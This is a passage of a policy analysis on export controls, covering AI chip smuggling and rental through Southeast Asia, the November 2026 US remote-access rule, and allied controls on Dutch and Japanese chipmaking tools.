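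Trade restrictions are unlikely to decide whether the remaining non-members join the chemical weapons treaty, except perhaps for South Sudan. Dawn's *N Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban* reported that Egypt, Israel, Lebanon and Syria gave regional conflict as their reason for staying out. The OPCW's director-general, Rogelio Pfirter, rejected this because many other countries in war zones had joined. Still, a government that thinks its security is at stake will not give up much for easier access to chemicals such as ink ingredients. North Korea already does without most foreign trade.

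Lebanon and Syria both joined later, Syria under very different pressure. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened military strikes. Syria then accepted a US-Russian proposal to give up its chemical weapons under the convention.

A trade ban on non-members may bring a country into a treaty, but it does not penalise members that cheat. The OPCW (2026) reports that the former Syrian regime withheld information about the extent of its chemical weapons programme. Between November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams visited eight undeclared locations that might have been part of it. Britain told the November 2026 conference that the gravest threat to the convention was Russia, a member, which it accused of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

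### What the members must control

Trade bans on non-members work only if members control goods or markets that outsiders need. The Montreal Protocol's members included the main producers of CFCs, which small importing countries needed, and the richest markets for refrigerators and electronics, which South Korea needed for its exports. India and China could eventually have made CFCs for their own people, so the members had to offer them further incentives to join.

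Members must also be willing to give up trade with non-members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was unwilling to do so when it made an exception for India, and members of the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would face the same choice whenever a large customer stayed outside.

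## AI chips resold and rented through third countries, 2022–2026

The United States wrote its controls on AI chips alone, with China as the main target, and the Asian countries that many of the chips pass through never promised to enforce them. A US-China agreement to limit computing power would also depend on these countries, because each government would want to know what the other's companies could buy or rent in places like Malaysia and Singapore.

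### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, issued its first controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal summary, the new rules were based on a chip's performance density, roughly how much computing it does for its size, instead of the speed of its connections to other chips. They also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to deal with transshipment.

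Another change in October 2023 required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to an independent Malaysian company.

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for AI chip sales. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a system with 18 countries in the top tier and limits for other countries on how many chips certain data-centre operators could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that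 it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

The older controls on China stayed in force. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad. Exporters did not need a licence to supply other buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, so an American exporter could lawfully send those buyers as many chips as they ordered.

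### Shipping a chip and renting one

A trader who forwards a restricted chip from Malaysia to China without a licence breaks American law. Until November 2026, a Malaysian data centre that kept the chip and rented it to a Chinese customer faced much less legal risk. The customer receives only the results of the computing work, though these may include a finished AI model.

BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this advice widely cited. But in May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence use, and that a foreign company doing such work could end up on the Entity List, its list of companies that need a licence to receive American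 goods.

BIS now says that the rules always covered some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this argument rests on the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule. On this reading, a supplier already needed a licence if a Chinese company indirectly bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the requirement as a prohibition that nobody had noticed. BIS's claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice and with its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its legal authority over remote access. Most companies had good reason to think that renting was lawful.

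Their behaviour fits that belief. According to the same National Law Review article, demand for chips fell in China while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular members of the world's top ten importers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. American companies also rented out computing power, and Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

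Renting is better for Washington than smuggling in one respect, because a government can order a data centre in Malaysia to drop a customer but can do little about a chip in Shanghai. However, a customer that has trained a model on rented chips keeps the model when the lease ends.

### From a Malaysian buyer to a Shanghai data centre

The most direct evidence of chips passing through a third country comes from Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server manufacturer. On 30 November 2026, the company discussed a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte had traced the rack, a GB300 NVL72, by its serial numbers. The company had legally delivered it to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025.

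Gigabyte said it had the necessary export permits and an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer, which it did not name, to explain, and will stop supplying the customer if it confirms a breach. The serial numbers are good evidence of where the rack started and ended up, but they don't show who moved it or whether the first buyer knew where it was going.

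### The American indictments

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. According to CFO Dive, each faces three conspiracy counts, one each for conspiring to violate export law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The authorities arrested two of them and treated the third as a fugitive, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's copy of the announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The Justice Department quoted the US attorney as saying that the defendants did it "all to drive sales and generate revenues", which would make the damage to the controls a side effect rather than their aim.

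Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, names the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. OBON allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers to build AI infrastructure in Thailand, but the servers went to customers in China. American officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed the problem, because OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space to run them and did not have it. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

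Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity, and that owning servers helps a startup raise money for a building. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers. Companies sometimes order equipment before they have somewhere to put it, but this purchase was large enough, compared with the country's whole capacity, to justify asking where the servers would go. An inspector could later have checked whether they were drawing power there.

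A federal indictment of late September 2026 against the owner of Earthmade Computer, the Californian server business, alleges a similar scheme through Malaysia and Singapore. The charges in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) concern servers worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) lists the three counts as conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. It also reports the following allegations:

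- Earthmade ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur.
- A co-conspirator soon afterwards emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.
- In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipment companies in Malaysia.

If the email is genuine, at least one official in a transit country knew about a shipment. The email does not show what the official did about it, or that the Malaysian government approved.

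### Charges in Singapore and seizures in Malaysia

Singapore's cases concern fraud and the proceeds of crime. *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that prosecutors had charged five people and six companies by November 2026. Four of the companies face charges of making false claims when they bought servers. According to Outlook India, the alleged false claim was that Singaporean companies would be the end users of equipment from suppliers including Dell and Super Micro.

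The latest defendant, who held senior posts at two companies, faces 41 charges over 917 servers. The companies allegedly bought the servers from another defendant, Aperia International, between May 2024 and February 2025, with reason to believe they came from criminal activity. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000. The authorities have also frozen the sale of a property worth about S$55 million. Tom's Hardware points out that investigators have not found that the servers ended up in China.

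Malaysian customs officers have stopped some shipments before they left the country. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, and on 15 October they found another 30 worth about $12 million. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that both shipments carried false customs declarations. Officials suspect that one network was behind at least five attempts, worth more than $25 million in total. They have not disclosed the type of chip or the final destination, so China is the most likely destination but is unconfirmed.

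### Megaspeed and the 240,000 chips

The Information, an American technology publication, made the largest allegation, which also has the least official confirmation. It alleged that companies in China and Singapore had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China. It valued the shipments at $7.5 billion or more, roughly $31,000 a chip, and linked them to Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Outlook India notes that Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

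Part of the difficulty is that Megaspeed's business could lawfully own large numbers of chips. The Information describes two routes: moving the hardware into China, and renting it to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Purchase records look the same for both, so someone has to visit the data centres and count the chips to tell them apart.

Megaspeed says that it has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and that BIS has carried out inspections. It says it has always prioritized compliance, but it has not published how many chips it owns or what the inspectors found. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of its imports, and Singapore is investigating Megaspeed. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country.

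Financing documents connected the Shanghai rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive, which gives investigators another lead. But the rack held only 72 chips, or 0.03% of 240,000.

### How much Chinese computing power was smuggled

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. If a third is right, stopping all smuggling would have left China with about two thirds of its computing power, plus any chips it might have made or bought lawfully instead. The controls would then have let in a large amount of hardware while still forcing much of Chinese industry to rely on weaker or domestic chips.

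The same article summarises a report by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that gets most of its funding from the US government. It found much smaller sums wherever it could follow individual transactions:

| What C4ADS traced | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese research institutions bought, July 2025 to January 2026 | $1.7 million |
| Similar purchases in several earlier years of government records | $6.48 million |
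| Chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2022–2025 | $13.4 million |
| Hardware attributed to Megaspeed alone | $4.6 billion |

The first three amounts together are less than 0.5% of the last, so nearly the whole total depends on what one company did with its purchases. C4ADS regards Megaspeed's ownership as unresolved, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't establish where the chips are. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so its smaller figures are probably too low.

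American officials believe that China has smuggled more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg's sources. Dozens of data centres under construction in western China could hold about that many. The officials' figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict The Information's 240,000, but it is a judgement by unnamed people whose evidence is not public. Nvidia disputes the premise, arguing that Huawei's progress has made smuggling unnecessary.

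None of these estimates measures all the restricted computing that Chinese companies use, which includes both chips smuggled into China and chips rented abroad. The amount rented abroad may also be large if Patel's description of Malaysia is accurate. Recorded seizures are a poor guide to either amount. The shipments that Malaysian officials tied to the suspected network come to about a third of 1% of the sum alleged against Megaspeed and its partners.

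### What Malaysia and Singapore gain

A country gains little from servers that stop at its airport for a few days. The trader keeps most of the profit and, if his company exists only for one deal, has little to lose. A data centre is worth far more to its host because it brings construction, foreign investment and long-term customers for land and electricity. Malaysia could therefore stop smuggling without losing much, but turning away Chinese tenants would threaten an industry it had spent years building.

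Hosts also benefit from staying neutral, because they can sell space to Chinese companies and buy chips from American ones. This depends on both governments tolerating it, and the US government has become less willing to.

Malaysia acted first against smuggling. In July 2025, at Washington's request, it began to require permits for the export, transit and transshipment of advanced American AI chips, using the Strategic Trade Act it had passed after the Khan affair. The two airport seizures of 2026 show that customs officers have enforced the rule at least sometimes. Yet The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop the re-export of chips. This seems to conflict with the permit rule, which was already in force when the GB300 rack arrived in late 2025. The government has not explained whether the problem is a gap in the rule or a failure to enforce it.

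Singapore has kept more distance from the American rules. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it will prosecute fraud and breaches of its own laws. Someone who lies to Dell about who will use its servers can therefore go to prison in Singapore, but sending the same servers to China may not break Singaporean law if nobody lied. American suppliers can make this position more useful to Washington by requiring every buyer to state in writing where the servers will go, because Singapore's police can then investigate false statements.

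The neutral countries that dealt with CoCom also cooperated only partly, but they had their own advanced factories and other Western suppliers. Malaysia and Singapore have no comparable replacement for Nvidia's chips. The obvious alternative is Huawei, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using its Ascend chips risked violating American export rules.

Malaysia's response to the next American rule suggests that this dependence matters. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. On 30 November he urged Nvidia to share the names of its Malaysian buyers and the results of its customer checks. His deputy told parliament that Malaysia would comply with the American rules on data centres and had directed local operators using the most advanced chips to follow them.

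### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text in the Federal Register, extends controls to rental and to more of the countries on the smuggling routes. The main changes for an exporter or data centre are:

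| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Sending restricted chips to China | Licence | Licence |
| Sending them to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere | Licence | Licence |
| Sending them to any other company in Malaysia or Singapore | No licence | Licence, unless the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Supplying a data centre abroad that rents Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Widely treated as lawful, though BIS disputes this in some cases | Licence |

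The threshold of 12 million TPP measures speed. The rule sets no limit on the total number of operations, so a customer that stays below the threshold can use the chips for as long as it likes. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, so it takes about 750 of them to reach the threshold (12,000,000/16,000). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for H100s or H200s, citing TechCrunch. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them.

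The control covers companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the control applies wherever the data centre is, including in an allied country.

The rule adds together the chips in *linked data centres*, which are separate sites that share work or computing resources over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between buildings. It is less clear how the rule would treat several unconnected data centres that each rent a Chinese company less than 12 million TPP. These would be of little use for training one large model, but they could still run finished models for many users, since each request needs only a small part of the total computing power.

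The rule also deals with intermediaries. Under the explanation published with it, a data centre in Thailand may need a licence to serve a non-Chinese customer that trains or supplies AI models for a Chinese company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the requirement still applies to the chips after the original sale. If a data centre that once served only local customers starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese ones, its owner or operator needs American permission, even if the chips have been there for years.

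### Customer checks and the 90-day deadline

BIS has few people abroad to find out who is using a chip, so it has passed much of that work to suppliers. The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide the restricted access. To show that it lacks such knowledge, it must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether companies or people from a restricted country own or control any of them. National Law Review (2026) describes a data centre's refusal to answer as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Katten and Holland & Knight read the rule more strictly, as a presumption that the supplier knows of the forbidden use.

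This puts pressure on companies with a lot to lose. Nvidia or Dell will not risk its whole export business for one customer, and a data centre needs future deliveries of chips. But the checks depend on honest answers, and a determined intermediary can hide its real owner from a supplier. Prosecutors say this has already happened with shipments of servers.

Data centres that were already renting "significant volumes" to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't get one may face restrictions on future exports. An exception covers computing used only by *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. It excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, such as a chatbot.

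### Licences by country

Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which BIS considers likely routes to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. India is not on the list, although C4ADS names it as one of the routes. Outlook India notes that the Indian government has confirmed no comparable smuggling case.

Under a separate arrangement, exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only approved companies, and officials will presume approval. They decide applications for the other five countries case by case, considering how effective each country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. CoCom offered the neutral countries a similar bargain, with easier licences for those that adopted its controls. Malaysia now has more to gain from such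 a bargain than Sweden did, because the American government controls access to the chips that Malaysian data-centre operators want.

Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for shipments to their own sites in the five countries, but their suppliers must report each month how many chips were shipped, to whom and where. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, since a Malaysian operator has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in Malaysia can install the same chips immediately. The worldwide limit on renting to Chinese customers still applies to the American companies.

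The tighter rules for chip factories also create new obstacles for chip designers in some friendly countries. Designers headquartered in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized", so a foreign factory may need a licence to supply those without a separate approval.

### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Consequences could include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips and a worse status in the American export system. Foreign companies and people involved could also be added to the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving American goods.

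Restricting a country's other exports would give its government a stronger reason to act than fining a trader would. If the United States restricted imports of Malaysian electronics, for example, manufacturers with no connection to AI chips would press their government to control the data centres. But the restrictions would also punish many people who had done nothing wrong. The threat also has to be believable, and the United States has often hesitated to punish friendly countries that undercut its sanctions on other states. Nor has it defined how much smuggling a government must overlook before that government "tolerates" evasion.

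The rule also has legal and political weaknesses. WilmerHale observes that it appears to extend BIS's authority from goods to a service that foreign companies provide, and that BIS had earlier sought a law to do this. A data centre could cite that earlier attempt if it challenged the rule in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule is interim and open for comments until January 2027, so BIS could still change it.

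Its first reported effect was that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. The pause may reduce smuggling for a while because there are fewer new servers to smuggle, but the chips already in the region remain. By early December it was too soon to know how many Chinese tenants would leave, or whether they would move to another country or buy chips lawfully for use at home.

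### The chips that Washington licensed

Chinese companies have been able to buy some of these chips lawfully since the United States relaxed its controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips going to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The two main limits are a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

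The US government has since licensed nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, almost four times the number that The Information alleges smugglers moved. If the licensed chips are each as fast as an H200, the total is also about 1,200 times what a data centre abroad may rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

The number of licensed chips now running in China could, however, be far below 900,000, because a company with a licence may buy fewer chips than the licence permits, or none. China's government discourages and restricts purchases of American chips because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic ones, though in 2026 it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A 25% tariff on the H200 also makes lawful purchases more expensive.

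Selling chips openly has some advantages over leaving the trade to smugglers. The American government can choose the buyers, attach conditions and collect the tariff, and lawful sales reduce the premium that makes smuggling profitable. But selling H200s does not remove the demand for faster chips that remain banned, such as the Blackwells in the Shanghai rack. The licences also make it harder to ask third parties for sacrifices. Malaysia is supposed to give up Chinese tenants whose computers would stay on Malaysian soil, even though an American company may ship chips of the same class to China itself.

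## The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

China would not have to smuggle or rent foreign AI chips if it could make enough good ones itself. Its chip factories, or *fabs*, depend on machines that mostly come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The United States began restricting sales of these machines in October 2022, in the same rules that covered AI chips, but American companies made only some of them.

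### Five companies in three countries

A fab builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. Machines deposit thin films of material, print a pattern on them with light (*lithography*), etch away what is not needed, then clean and measure the result. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by a US congressional committee on competition with China, estimates that five companies supply 80–85% of the market for these tools:

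| Company | Country | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most kinds of tool except lithography |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Measurement and inspection |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography, with about 83% of that market |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching, deposition, cleaning |

The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML sells the machines. ASML also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are *immersion* models, which print through a film of water to get finer detail. By 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world market, but they did not have a commercially viable DUV machine.

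According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, Washington needed its allies to restrict the tools that only they made and to stop their companies from selling substitutes for the tools that American companies could no longer sell.

### The understanding of January 2023

The Dutch had already blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Talks in Washington ended on 27 January 2023 with a wider understanding. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the Netherlands and Japan would extend some of the American controls to ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon, a Japanese maker of lithography machines.

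The three governments published no joint text. A source quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) said Japan and the Netherlands were worried about Chinese retaliation. When they announced their own rules two months later, neither named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States.

Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and required licences for 23 kinds of equipment used in several stages of chipmaking. The Dutch rules followed in September and mainly covered ASML's most advanced immersion lithography machines. Because the three governments have no common text, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular sale broke their understanding, and the governments themselves may disagree about what they promised. The members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, had at least agreed on common lists of restricted goods.

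The American rules remained stricter than the Dutch and Japanese ones. They barred American companies from selling most tools to certain Chinese companies without a licence, while the allies restricted fewer tools and fewer buyers. The American rules also stopped Americans from servicing machines in fabs that make advanced chips.

Chinese buyers quickly switched to an older machine. Between 2023 and 2024, their orders for two of ASML's newly restricted immersion machines fell to zero, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The older model can also make advanced chips, though less efficiently, and ASML could still sell it to most Chinese fabs.

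### How much of the trade was backfill?

Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List wants an etching machine. Lam has to refuse the order, but Tokyo Electron can legally sell the company a comparable machine, in which case the control achieves almost nothing. If ASML sells the same company a lithography machine, the sale weakens the control but doesn't replace an American sale, because no American company makes such machines.

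The committee collected sales figures from all five toolmakers. It counted a Chinese buyer as restricted if the buyer was on the Entity List or one of two other American government lists. Sales to companies that were restricted at the time were:

| Sellers | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | About $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

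The 2022 figures are calculated from the committee's findings that American companies' sales fell by 56% and that their foreign competitors' sales more than tripled. The American companies lost about $1 billion in annual sales, while the foreign companies gained at least $2.8 billion. Even if every lost American order had gone to ASML or Tokyo Electron, those orders would account for little more than a third of their gain.

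ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the 2024 sales and had no American rival for most of them. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is more likely to be backfill, because the company competes directly with all three American companies. But some of its buyers were probably existing customers that Washington had only recently put on a list, so their orders would count as new sales to restricted companies.

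These figures may also understate backfill. Chinese demand was booming, so American sales to these buyers might have grown without the controls instead of staying at $1.8 billion. The allies' companies clearly kept selling, but the data don't show how many of their orders American companies would otherwise have won.

American companies found other Chinese customers too. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to restricted companies fell by about $900 million, but its total sales to China rose from about $4.4 billion to $6.3 billion. The committee suspects that Lam redirected sales to other Chinese companies that were taking over the restricted companies' role, and that the United States restricted only later. The committee did not accuse any of the five toolmakers of breaking the law.

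### Stockpiling and lawful sales

The five companies' total sales to China rose 66%, from about $23 billion in 2022 to $38 billion in 2024. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about a quarter to 39% over the same period. According to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), China's share of revenue in 2024 was 44% at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials.

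The controls were never meant to stop much of this trade. At four of the five companies, 55% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from buyers that were still not on any of the American lists in February 2025. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and needs tools to make them. Toolmakers could often get licences to sell even to restricted companies. American officials approved 149 of the 262 applications that two toolmakers made to supply the Chinese chipmaker SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024.

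China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen:

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% of equipment sales |
| 2024 | About 40% of equipment sales, or 36% of all revenue |
| 2025 | 29.1% of all revenue |
| January–September 2026 | 19% of all revenue |

The equipment figures and the 2026 figure come from *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a December 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times. According to the analysis, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron still depend on China more than ASML does. The 2025 figure comes from *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

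Stockpiling would produce a surge followed by a decline, because buyers who expect stricter rules order early and need less later. By one estimate, China now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. But the decline doesn't prove stockpiling, because China's share of sales can also fall when sales elsewhere grow. Chinese companies can stockpile without an outsider's help. They had time to order in the months between the January 2023 understanding and the national rules, and they will have time again whenever Washington announces a new control in advance.

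### The foreign direct product rule

A *foreign direct product rule* extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* created two such rules for chipmaking tools. One covers listed advanced tools sent anywhere in China. The other covers a wider range of tools if the deal involves any of a group of Chinese companies, which initially numbered 16, according to the law firm Covington.

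A foreign tool can fall under either rule in three ways:

- It is a direct product of listed American technology or software.
- It comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product.
- It contains a part, such as a chip, that comes from such a plant.

The last test is the broadest. BIS presumes that every chip was made using at least one American machine, so it treats even one chip in a tool as a warning sign that the rule for listed companies applies. Modern chipmaking machines are full of electronics, so few could avoid this warning sign.

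However, BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from most of this. It said their governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal power to control the tools themselves. For the list of advanced tools, other countries can get the same exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

An exporter in an exempt country usually asks its own government, rather than Washington, for permission. That government can allow sales that the United States would refuse. The exemption depends largely on where the tool is shipped from, so a Japanese company's factory in Malaysia may need an American licence for a machine that its factory in Japan could export without one.

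The design rewarded the Netherlands and Japan for controlling the most advanced tools but did not require them to match the American restrictions on particular Chinese companies. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could therefore keep selling to Chinese buyers that their American rivals had lost. By contrast, CoCom's neutral partners earned easier licences in stages as they tightened their controls.

Washington can threaten to end an exemption, but the threat works only on a company that cannot do without American technology. ASML's machines use light sources that the company makes in San Diego and would struggle to replace. Every toolmaker also needs chips, and to avoid the rule it would have to get them from a factory without American equipment, which China is still trying to build. Simpler tools and parts are easier to redesign without American technology, and each time Washington uses the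 rule, it gives foreign suppliers another reason to try.

### South Korean and German suppliers

South Korea took no part in the 2023 understanding and is not one of the 33 exempt countries. Without the foreign direct product rule, a South Korean maker of deposition or cleaning equipment could have taken orders that companies in the three countries had to refuse. The committee names South Korea, along with Malaysia and Israel, as a centre of tool production that the rule now covers. South Korea gets partial relief as an ally. To supply the Chinese companies singled out in the rule, South Korean exporters need an American licence for only one category of tools, and they don't need even that licence if South Korea imposes equivalent controls.

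Germany is exempt. Its most important supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, is the only source of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Chinese companies that want to build lithography machines lack optics of this quality, so German optics could undermine the controls more than a shipment of finished machines would, by helping China make its own. Zeiss has a reason not to sell to these companies, because it would be helping competitors of ASML, its own customer. A smaller supplier of less specialised parts has less reason to hold back. The committee wants the allies to control important components as well as complete tools.

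### Servicing installed machines

A ban on sales does not affect the machines already in China, but these need regular repairs, spare parts and software updates. American companies need a licence from BIS to provide these services and supplies to restricted fabs that make advanced chips. As ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including machines whose sale they would now forbid.

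ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to the Chinese technology company Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but ASML could still serve both companies from the Netherlands.

Supporters of a servicing ban, such as the Vandenberg Coalition in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), argue that China's DUV machines need constant servicing by ASML. If so, a ban could reduce China's production of advanced chips much sooner than another limit on sales would.

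Opponents reply that Chinese engineers would take the machines apart, copy them and learn to maintain them. A lithography expert quoted under a pseudonym by Hindustan Times expects maintenance to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff. Both sides could be right, since production might fall at first and China's toolmakers might gain skills later. The better choice would then depend on whether the next few years matter more than the following decade.

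### American attempts to compel the allies

The committee's 2025 report recommended that Washington first offer the allies incentives, such as lower tariffs and joint investment. If they still refused to align their controls, Washington should then apply the foreign direct product rule to their tools, according to the report.

Members of both parties introduced a similar plan, the MATCH Act, in April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match the American controls, which the government could extend by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to restrict their equipment itself. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that this could block a sale between two foreign companies of a machine made entirely outside the United States.

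ChinaTalk stresses that the bill would also write the existing controls into law, so no president could loosen them alone. This might reassure allies that Washington will not abandon them after they give up sales. They have reason to worry, since the Trump administration has licensed exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China. But the law would leave American negotiators with less to offer China in a future bargain.

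The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

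The disagreement is narrower than the one over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, when the allies rejected the whole aim of the American controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in June that his government shared the security concerns but preferred to judge each licence application separately.

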